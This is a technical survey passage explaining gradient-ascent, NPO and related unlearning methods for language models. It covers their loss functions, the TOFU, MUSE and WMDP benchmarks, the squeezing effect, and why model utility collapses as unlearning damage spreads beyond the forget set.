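# Gradient-ascent and negative-preference unlearning in language models

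## What unlearning is meant to achieve and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. There are several reasons to do this for large language models. They can memorise personal data and repeat it, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the erasure of such data. Authors have sued AI companies over copyrighted text in training corpora. Researchers also want to remove knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Deleting the data and training a new model on the rest would remove its influence, but this costs far too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to adjust the existing model that give nearly the same result.

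### Predictions and losses

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. For every token $v$ in its vocabulary it computes a number called the logit, $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probabilities sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

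The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the training data. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. An answer with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

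Comparing two models calls for a measure of distance between whole distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions agree:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

### The goal and its substitute

An unlearning problem starts from two sets of data. The forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ holds examples on which the model should behave as before. There are also two models to keep in mind. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before unlearning, kept frozen for comparison. The retrained model is what the same training would have produced without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the task as fine-tuning the reference model until it behaves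 like the retrained one. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the same aim as a minimisation, with $p^*$ for the output distribution of the retrained model and $D$ for any measure of distance:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

In practice nobody can minimise this distance directly. Computing it takes the retrained model, and a developer who had the retrained model would simply use it. Most methods that change the model's parameters minimise a substitute instead:

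$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; \mathcal{D}_f) + \lambda \, \ell_r(\theta; \mathcal{D}_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ drives forgetting, the retain loss $\ell_r$ protects everything else, and the weight $\lambda \geq 0$ balances the two. Most researchers use one of two retain losses, either the cross-entropy on the retain set or the KL divergence between the current model's predictions and the reference model's on retain-set text. Both give the model a definite target to match. The methods differ in their forget loss.

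### Three families of forget loss

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve methods into three families. One family uses divergence-driven objectives, which move the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the reference model without training it to give a particular replacement answer. The simplest case is gradient ascent (GA), which raises the prediction loss on the forget set. The family also includes negative preference optimization (NPO) and its simplified variant, SimNPO.

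The classification looks odd at first. The reference model appears in the NPO loss, but neither the GA loss nor the SimNPO loss contains it. What puts them in the family is their starting point. Unlearning begins with the parameters of the reference model, and for any forget-set answer

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

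The last term doesn't change during unlearning, so any step that lowers the answer's log-likelihood lowers its log-ratio to the reference model by the same amount, whether or not the formula includes that ratio. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimNPO, uses "divergence" to mean deviation from the state that training had reached, the opposite of convergence.

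The second family, representation misalignment, changes the network's internal activations. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pulls an intermediate layer's activations $M_\theta(x)$ on forget-set text towards a fixed multiple of a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ by minimising $\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$. This is meant to leave later layers with activations they can do little with. A retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text near their original values.

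Refusal training, or rejection-based unlearning, trains the model to replace the true answer with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer". The forget loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the refusal. Some versions use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and mark the refusal as better and the true answer as worse.

RMU and refusal training have end points, but neither matches the retrained model, which does not have random activations and will often guess rather than decline when asked about something absent from its training data. A divergence-driven loss has no end point, because it rewards only distance from the reference model, even though the aim is to resemble the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient ascent may at first bring the model closer to the retrained model, but that continuing in the same direction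 makes it diverge to infinity.

How much unlearning should lower the probability of an answer depends on the question. Carmen Montenegro, an invented author in the TOFU benchmark, writes historical fiction. A model retrained without the data about her would still give "historical fiction" some probability, because it is a common genre, but would give almost none to the exact title of one of her books. To match that model, unlearning must lower the first probability a little and the second a great deal. The forget set does not specify these amounts. The learning rate, the number of steps, the retain loss and the shape of the forget loss together determine how far each probability falls.

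### TOFU: a retrained model at low cost

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, makes it practical to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because these authors are invented, a model can learn the facts about them only through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B or the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs produces the reference model, and fine-tuning a fresh copy on everything except the forget set produces the retrained model. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

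TOFU's measure of forgetting rests on the truth ratio. For each question $q$, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers on the same template, and the ratio compares their probabilities:

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

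The exponents correct for answer length. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. A low ratio means the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to false ones, even if it no longer generates the true answer.

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the forget set. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Researchers count unlearning as successful when the p-value is above the customary threshold of 0.05, because the test then detects no significant difference between the models. Maini and colleagues measured a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ for Llama-2-7B on the 10% forget set before any unlearning.

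Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on sample size, and the forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 questions. By the test's standard approximation, a largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of roughly 0.4 with 40 questions and less than one in a million with 400, so forget qualities from different splits are not comparable. The test also uses only a single ratio and does not measure whether the model can still write a sentence. On the larger forget sets, the models in the original study that reached high forget quality had become unusable.

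Model utility measures how well the model retains what it was not meant to forget. It combines three measures: the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better), and ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one by their longest common sequence of words. TOFU takes each measure on three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.31, while the ordinary average is 0.81.

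### MUSE: real text and traces of membership

*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) follows the same plan as TOFU but uses real documents, grouped into two corpora. In News, the forget and retain sets are both BBC articles. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set comes from a fan-written wiki about it. The two base models, each with 7 billion parameters, had not been trained on this material beforehand. One fine-tuned copy serves as the reference model, and another, fine-tuned on the retain set alone, serves as the retrained model.

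VerbMem measures verbatim memory. The model receives the opening tokens of a forget-set passage, and ROUGE-L scores its continuation against the real one. KnowMem measures knowledge by using ROUGE-L to score the model's answers to questions about the text. MUSE also uses KnowMem on the retain set to measure utility, and this score should stay high.

Unlearning without a target level can remove too much, as the News scores (out of 100) show. On the forget set, the reference model has a VerbMem of 58.4 and a KnowMem of 63.9. The retrained model, which never saw those articles, still reaches 20.8 and 33.1, because news prose is partly predictable and some answers can be guessed. Gradient ascent scores 0 on both, which overshoots the retrained model, although it would be a perfect result if lower were always better.

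PrivLeak asks whether an outsider could detect that the forget set had once been in the training data. The attack compares forget-set passages with unseen passages of the same kind, using a statistic (Min-K% Prob) built on how probable the model finds a passage's least likely tokens. The AUC, the area under the attack's ROC curve, is the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. It is near 0 for the reference model on News and near 0.5 for the retrained model. PrivLeak expresses the difference as a percentage:

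$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{unlearned}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{retrained})}$$

Strongly negative values mean that the model still assigns the passages unusually high probability. Strongly positive values mean that it finds them less probable than text it has never seen, which reveals just as clearly that they were in the training data. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. A broken model can score well even on this metric. Gradient ascent on News scores 5.2%, just outside the accepted range, with a retain-set KnowMem of zero. The model probably finds all news text about equally improbable by then, so the attack can barely distinguish the passages from unseen text. The last two of the six criteria measure how well the model retains its utility as the forget set grows and as removal requests follow one another.

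### WMDP: knowledge from pretraining

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests a capability rather than recall of specific documents. The published version contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, because publishing a list of the dangerous facts would be hazardous. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

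The forget set consists of biology papers and GitHub documents on cyberattack topics, and includes none of the test questions. The retain set is usually Wikipedia text (the Wikitext corpus). Each test question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest logit. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a method succeeds when it lowers accuracy to about that level while preserving accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in the same format. Zephyr-7B, one of the first models in these experiments, scores 65.5% on biosecurity and 42.9% on cybersecurity before unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it, alongside Phi-1.5.

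TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune the model on the material to be forgotten, while WMDP does not. The extra step provides a retrained model for comparison, but in their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning substantially reduced instruction-following, so unlearning begins from an already weakened model. WMDP starts from an intact model whose knowledge came from pretraining, which is closer to what a developer would face. However, it has no retrained model for comparison and uses the 25% mark by convention instead. A model that had never seen the hazardous papers could still score somewhat higher by ruling out implausible options.

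Accuracy near 25% also does not show whether the model has lost the knowledge or the ability to answer anything. For this reason, the same benchmark study also has models write out their answers and computes an entailment score. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, checks whether the correct answer follows from each written response. The score is the share of responses for which it does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.70 before unlearning. Lower is better on forget-set questions, but nonsense also scores zero because it entails nothing, so the model's writing and reasoning on other subjects must be tested too.

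## Gradient ascent and the terms added to restrain it

Ren and colleagues trace gradient ascent in language models back to earlier work on classifiers. To make a classifier forget some of its training examples, researchers trained it on those examples with the sign of the loss reversed, a baseline usually known as NegGrad. Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used ascent to make GPT-Neo models forget particular training sequences. They reported little or no loss of general ability and, to their surprise, some gains. In the most favourable cases, accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the model with 125 million parameters, from 57.4% to 67.5% at 1.3 billion and from 62.2% to 70.1% at 2.7 billion.

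A year later Yao, Xu and Liu, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied ascent to harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucinations. The method needs only examples of what the model should not say, and it takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. They compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and reported a comparable rate of harmful answers in 2% of the computing time.

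These results contrast with the MUSE scores, where ascent wiped out the retain-set knowledge along with the forget set, partly because the early studies set an easier goal. Jang and colleagues proposed a guideline for when a sequence counts as forgotten, so training can stop at that point. Yao and colleagues wanted to eliminate harmful answers, so a model that responds to a dangerous request with nonsense meets their goal. Zhang and colleagues grant that such output may be tolerable for someone who only wants to block undesirable content, but it fails the stricter test of resembling the retrained model.

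### What one step does to the probabilities

The gradient-ascent loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over the forget set, for which $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}$ is the usual shorthand.

Each update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $L$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ordinary training uses a minus sign instead of the plus sign.

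This loss is meant to undo gradient descent, and in one idealised case it does. If a model had learned a single example by infinitely small gradient steps, ascent on that example would retrace the same path backwards. It would then continue past the starting point, because nothing in the loss marks where training began. Real training mixes the forget set with other data, so ascent on the forget set alone leads back along a different path. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that ascent is not an inverse of training, and cites a proof that ascent systematically fails to achieve forgetting in overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their data.

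The effect of a step is easiest to see at a single position in the text. Let $y$ be the target token, the one to be forgotten, and write $p_v$ for the probability of token $v$. Since $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, the derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -p_v & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

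Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, start their criticism of ascent from the same derivative. If the logits could move freely, one step of size $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

The target's logit falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta$ times its own probability. The changes add up to zero.

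Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary has to fill the gap in "Carmen Montenegro writes ___ fiction", and the target is "historical". The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ from two starting points. In the early state, the model still gives the target a high probability. In the late state, unlearning has reduced that probability to 1%, and the other three words have gained the difference in roughly their original proportions.

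| Token | Early: probability | Logit change | New probability | Late: probability | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| historical (target) | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.886 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| literary | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.069 | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 |
| crime | 0.03 | +0.03 | 0.034 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 |
| romantic | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.011 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 |

The gradient on the target is ten times larger in the late state, when there is almost nothing left to forget. Ascent lowers $p_y$, so the gradient, whose size is $1 - p_y$, grows to its maximum and stays there. In ordinary training the gradient has the same size, but it moves $p_y$ towards one and so shrinks as the model learns.

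The effect depends on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient ten times larger does not produce a step ten times longer. This rescaling preserves the relative sizes of different examples' gradients within a batch. If one example has a target probability of 0.01 and another has 0.90, the logit gradient of the first is about ten times larger, so the step mostly lowers the probability of an answer that the model has already stopped giving.

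The loss also has no lower bound. It falls by 2.3 whenever the target's probability drops by a factor of ten, whether from 0.9 to 0.09 or from 0.0001 to 0.00001, even though only the first drop visibly changes what the model writes. Training can keep lowering the loss only by widening the gap between the target's logit and the others without limit.

### The squeezing effect

All three alternatives gain logit in both states, but their probabilities behave differently. In the early state all of them become more likely. In the late state only "literary" does, and most of its gain comes from "crime" and "romantic", because the target had only 0.01 to give. The softmax function is responsible. A token's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes, so for small steps

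$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta\,(p_v - c), \qquad c = \sum_{u \neq y} p_u^2 - p_y(1 - p_y)$$

for every token other than the target. An alternative gains if its probability is above the threshold $c$ and loses if it is below. The threshold is −0.085 in the early state, so every alternative clears it, and 0.448 in the late state, where only "literary" does. The likeliest alternative can never fall below the threshold, because a sum of squared probabilities cannot exceed the largest probability in it.

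Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved for logistic regression that a step of gradient ascent lowers the target's probability and raises that of whichever other output was most likely beforehand. They also described a general tendency for likely outputs to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak, as it usually does in a pretrained model, and strongest when the target was already improbable. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent".

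They studied preference training with DPO, where lowering the probability of the rejected answer is a form of ascent. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. On 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases and answers to other questions. All of these answers became less likely during DPO, even the preferred one. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the log-likelihood of the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position. It rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data), faster than the log-likelihood of the preferred answer rises under ordinary fine-tuning.

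If ascent does most damage when the rejected answer is already improbable, making that answer more probable beforehand should help. They tested this by fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. The other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the model's most probable tokens gained it more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT judged this model's responses better than those from the standard procedure 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

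Unlearning usually starts from better conditions than DPO. A model fine-tuned on TOFU has memorised the forget set, so most target tokens start out as the model's most probable choice, and a step of ascent does little harm to the probabilities of the other tokens. As ascent makes the target tokens improbable, further steps become more harmful. The model has memorised much less of its pretraining text, such as the biology papers in WMDP, and many target tokens there are improbable from the start, so the squeezing should begin sooner.

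Cha and colleagues argue that ascent suffers from "gradient spread" because it raises the score of every other token in a large vocabulary, wasting effort on irrelevant ones. This is true of the logits at every stage, but of the probabilities only while the target is still likely. Later, the probability concentrates on a few likely alternatives, and even an irrelevant token with a probability of one in a million becomes less likely.

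Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that the likeliest alternatives to a memorised sentence are often its paraphrases, so making the exact wording less likely can make the same fact more likely to appear in different words. They offer this as the reason models unlearned with NPO still disclose what they should have forgotten. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* makes the more general point that softmax can only redistribute probability, and some of it will go to text that means the same thing.

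Plain ascent fails differently when carried much further. Li, Wang and colleagues ran it on TOFU's 10% task with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, who are a mechanic and a florist in the original data. The model repeated the word "always" until the output ended. The true answer's probability, its word overlap with the output and a rescaled truth ratio were all 0.00, which is perfect forgetting on these measures.

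The four-word example cannot explain why "always" became the most likely token, since it is an unlikely way to start a sentence about someone's father. The example treats the logits at each position as independent, but in a network every prediction depends on the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland write the actual change in predictions as the logit step multiplied by a matrix that measures how strongly an update on one input affects the predictions on another. A token that gains probability in one context can therefore gain it in others where it was never likely, and a few hundred forget-set answers can make the same token more likely everywhere.

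### The collapse on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tracked the decline by running ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 32 examples per step, and averaging the results over five random seeds. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell. Model utility quickly dropped to zero, the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply, and the answers turned into gibberish.

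On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. Six steps of 32 examples are fewer than five passes over the 40 questions. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then shrank to exponentially small values, so ascent never passed the test. Forget quality falls even as the model continues to forget, because ascent pushes the model's truth ratios past those of the retrained model.

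They attribute the speed of the collapse to the gradient, which does not shrink. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has weights $\theta_l$ for each class $l$. Once the probability of the true class is near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's weights is approximately the input $x$. Every further step therefore moves the weights by about the same amount, and the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. They prove that for NPO this distance grows only logarithmically.

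*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes gradient ascent as often effective on smaller datasets and typically limited to a few epochs to keep the model from collapsing. The best stopping time is hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues found that it varied greatly between tasks, with no pattern they could discern, and they could identify it only by comparison with TOFU's retrained model. Ren and colleagues also list high sensitivity to hyperparameters among the main weaknesses of ascent.

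Newer models have the same problem. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that ascent destroys the utility of Llama-3 models within tens of steps. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the ascent-based methods they tested, including NPO and SimNPO, tend to make models produce repeated abnormal tokens and lose much of their general usefulness.

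### Adding a loss on the retain set

The most common restraint is a retain loss. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, uses cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A full pass over the retain set would take a lot of compute, so Maini and colleagues drew one random retain-set example for each forget-set example. Compute therefore scales with the size of the forget set, but the sampled examples give little protection when that set is small. On the 1% task, five epochs use at most 200 of the 3,960 retain-set questions.

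Adding a retain loss helps but does not prevent the collapse. Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain loss usually outperformed those trained on the forget set alone. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, forget quality on the 1% task peaked at the sixth step both for ascent with a retain loss and for ascent alone, then declined in the same way. Cha and colleagues also saw performance decline as the updates continued, and say GradDiff is not a fundamental solution.

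Part of the reason is the relative size of the two gradients. Cross-entropy moves the logit of a retain-set token by $\eta\lambda(1 - p)$, which is small as long as the model predicts the token well. With $\lambda = 1$, a retained token with probability 0.95 produces a logit gradient of 0.05, while a forgotten token with probability 0.01 produces one of 0.99. The retain gradient becomes comparable only after the retained token has lost most of its probability. This is consistent with earlier findings, cited by Li, Wang and colleagues, that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates in GradDiff.

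A larger $\lambda$ shifts the balance between the two terms, but the combined loss still has no lower bound. Cross-entropy on the retain set cannot go below zero, while the ascent term can fall indefinitely. If the network is flexible enough to treat the two sets differently, training can always reduce the total further by lowering the probability of the forget set. One response, described by Ren and colleagues, is to divide the retain and forget gradients each by its own length before combining them, which keeps only their directions and prevents either from dominating.

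Zhang and colleagues isolated the problem in a small synthetic experiment. They generated 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points, with labels that were mostly 1 in the forget set and mostly 0 in the retain set, and trained a classifier with 128 adjustable weights. Because retraining such a model costs almost nothing, they could measure the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models on each set directly. With the two groups of points placed apart, ascent came within 0.005 of the retrained model on the forget set in fewer than 1,200 steps, both with and without a retain loss. On the retain set its distance kept growing in both cases, even though the experimenters had chosen the learning rates for ascent to keep training stable. The retain points were in the training loss the whole time, so missing data cannot be the explanation. (How far retained examples can protect knowledge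 that they do not contain is a separate matter.)

### Holding the retain set to the reference model's predictions

Cross-entropy trains the model towards the one token that happened to come next in the text. The other usual retain loss, the KL divergence from the reference model, holds the whole distribution where it was:

$$\mathcal{K}_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_r} \left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

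In KL minimisation, Maini and colleagues subtract the prediction loss on the forget set from a term of this form. If the logits could change independently, a descent step on the KL term would change the logit of each token $v$ by $\eta\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v) - \pi_\theta(v))$. This would raise the logits of tokens that have lost probability since unlearning began and lower the logits of those that have gained it.

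The KL term and cross-entropy behave differently when the text is hard to predict. Suppose the reference model gives the next word of a Wikipedia sentence a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over other reasonable words. Cross-entropy pushes that probability towards 1, so the model keeps learning the retain set during unlearning. The KL term pulls it back to 0.6 whether it has risen or fallen, which suits the aim of leaving behaviour unchanged. However, the model is identical to the reference model when unlearning begins, so the KL term's gradient is zero and it can only correct drift that has already happened.

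Papers differ on which model comes first in the KL penalty. Maini and colleagues and Yao and colleagues put the reference model first, while Zhang and colleagues and Ren and colleagues put the current model first. With the reference model first, the penalty is large where the current model assigns low probability to tokens that used to be likely. The reverse order penalises the current model most for assigning high probability to tokens that used to be very unlikely. A collapsing model does both, so the penalty increases with either order. Neither order gives the ascent term a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues found that ascent with a retain-set KL also failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05 on TOFU's 5% and 10% tasks.

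### Giving the model something else to say

Yao and colleagues combine three terms, each with its own step size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nor}}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}}$ is gradient ascent on the unwanted answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nor}}$ is the KL divergence from the reference model on ordinary text. The random-mismatch loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rdn}}$ is new. It trains the model with ordinary cross-entropy on forget-set prompts paired with random, unrelated answers. All three losses cover only the response tokens, so that ascent does not also lower the probability of the prompt.

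Under gradient ascent alone, the softmax determines where the probability removed from the target goes. The mismatch term directs it toward random answers made of ordinary sentences. Because this term is an ordinary training loss, it has a minimum, and its gradient shrinks as the model approaches that minimum. Yao and colleagues found that the term helped preserve the model's normal abilities. They tested the method on two OPT models and Llama-2-7B, using harmful answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as the forget set and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as the normal data. The models also gave fewer harmful answers to prompts they had not seen during unlearning.

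Despite the gain, this training has a drawback when the goal is to match the retrained model. It encourages a reply on an unrelated subject, whereas the retrained model would guess at Carmen Montenegro's genre. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a similar idea but mixes in losses on "safe answers", which are meant to partly redirect the ascent. Neither method is strictly divergence-driven, because both also train the model toward replacement replies. Both keep the unbounded ascent term, so the step sizes still determine whether it is restrained.

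### Maximising the divergence on the forget set

Some methods use the same KL divergence on the forget set with the opposite sign. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, insert small "unlearning layers" into a model and train only these, leaving the original parameters as they were. The original model acts as a teacher, which the modified one should follow on the retain set and contradict on the forget set:

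$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \alpha \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_r} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_f} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

They also add a loss for the model's main task and the negated language-modelling loss on the forget set, which is gradient ascent again. SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues developed for classifiers in the same year, also increases the divergence from the teacher on the forget set and reduces it on the retain set. It alternates between these two kinds of step and adds an ordinary training loss on the retain set.

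Replacing ascent by a divergence seems to offer an advantage. Ascent pushes down a single token, whereas this loss pushes down every token in proportion to the probability the reference model gave it, which would include likely synonyms of the answer. The step on the logits is

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\big(\pi_\theta(v) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\big)$$

and the four-word example shows how little changes in the end. With the early state as the reference model and the late state as the current one, the logits of "historical", "literary", "crime" and "romantic" move by −0.89, +0.54, +0.27 and +0.08. Under gradient ascent they moved by −0.99, +0.60, +0.30 and +0.09. The push on the target is again strongest when the model has already forgotten it, the probability again gathers on the likeliest alternative, and the divergence grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero.

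The two losses differ at the start of training. When the model is an exact copy of the reference model, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the divergence loss cannot start the unlearning by itself. Something else has to move the model first, such as newly inserted layers, randomness in training or the added ascent term.

With the current model first, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ has a maximum, but a model that reached it would be useless. It would put all its probability on the token least likely under the reference model. In the example, that token is "romantic", and the divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the least likely token would be a fragment that makes no sense in the sentence.

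Zhang and colleagues tracked this version of the divergence on the forget set during TOFU's 10% task. Under ascent, it grew extremely fast, with or without a retain loss. Under NPO, it grew much more slowly and levelled off at a moderate value after several epochs, and the model answered forget-set questions fluently but incorrectly. They concluded that a moderate, stable divergence is preferable to a large one, and that maximising the forget-set KL, as Chen and Yang had done, is probably a poor choice.

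The evidence for this is indirect. The comparison did not include Chen and Yang's method, and none of the experiments varied only the divergence. NPO and ascent differ in more than how far they move the model. But the conclusion does follow from the aim of unlearning. If the retrained model gave the four words probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, its divergence from the reference model would be 0.77, and maximising the divergence would push the unlearned model past that value towards 4.6. Stopping at exactly 0.77 would not be enough, because many other distributions have the same divergence, including some that put most of their probability on the wrong word.

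## Why the damage spreads beyond the forget set

Ascent on an answer about one invented novelist can harm answers about other people because all of a model's predictions depend on the same parameters. Let $L_f$ be the prediction loss on a forget-set example and $L_r$ the loss on any other example. An ascent step adds $\eta \nabla_\theta L_f$ to the parameters, so to first order the other loss changes by

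$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_r^\top \nabla_\theta L_f$$

If this product of gradients is positive, forgetting the first example worsens the model's prediction on the second. If it is zero, that prediction stays the same, and if it is negative, the prediction improves.

The output layer shows most easily what makes the product large. This layer multiplies a matrix of weights by a vector $h$, the network's internal description of the context, to produce the logits. For these weights alone,

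$$\nabla L_r^\top \nabla L_f = (h_r^\top h_f)\,(d_r^\top d_f)$$

where $d$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token. The first factor is large when the network represents the two contexts similarly, and the second when it makes similar errors in both.

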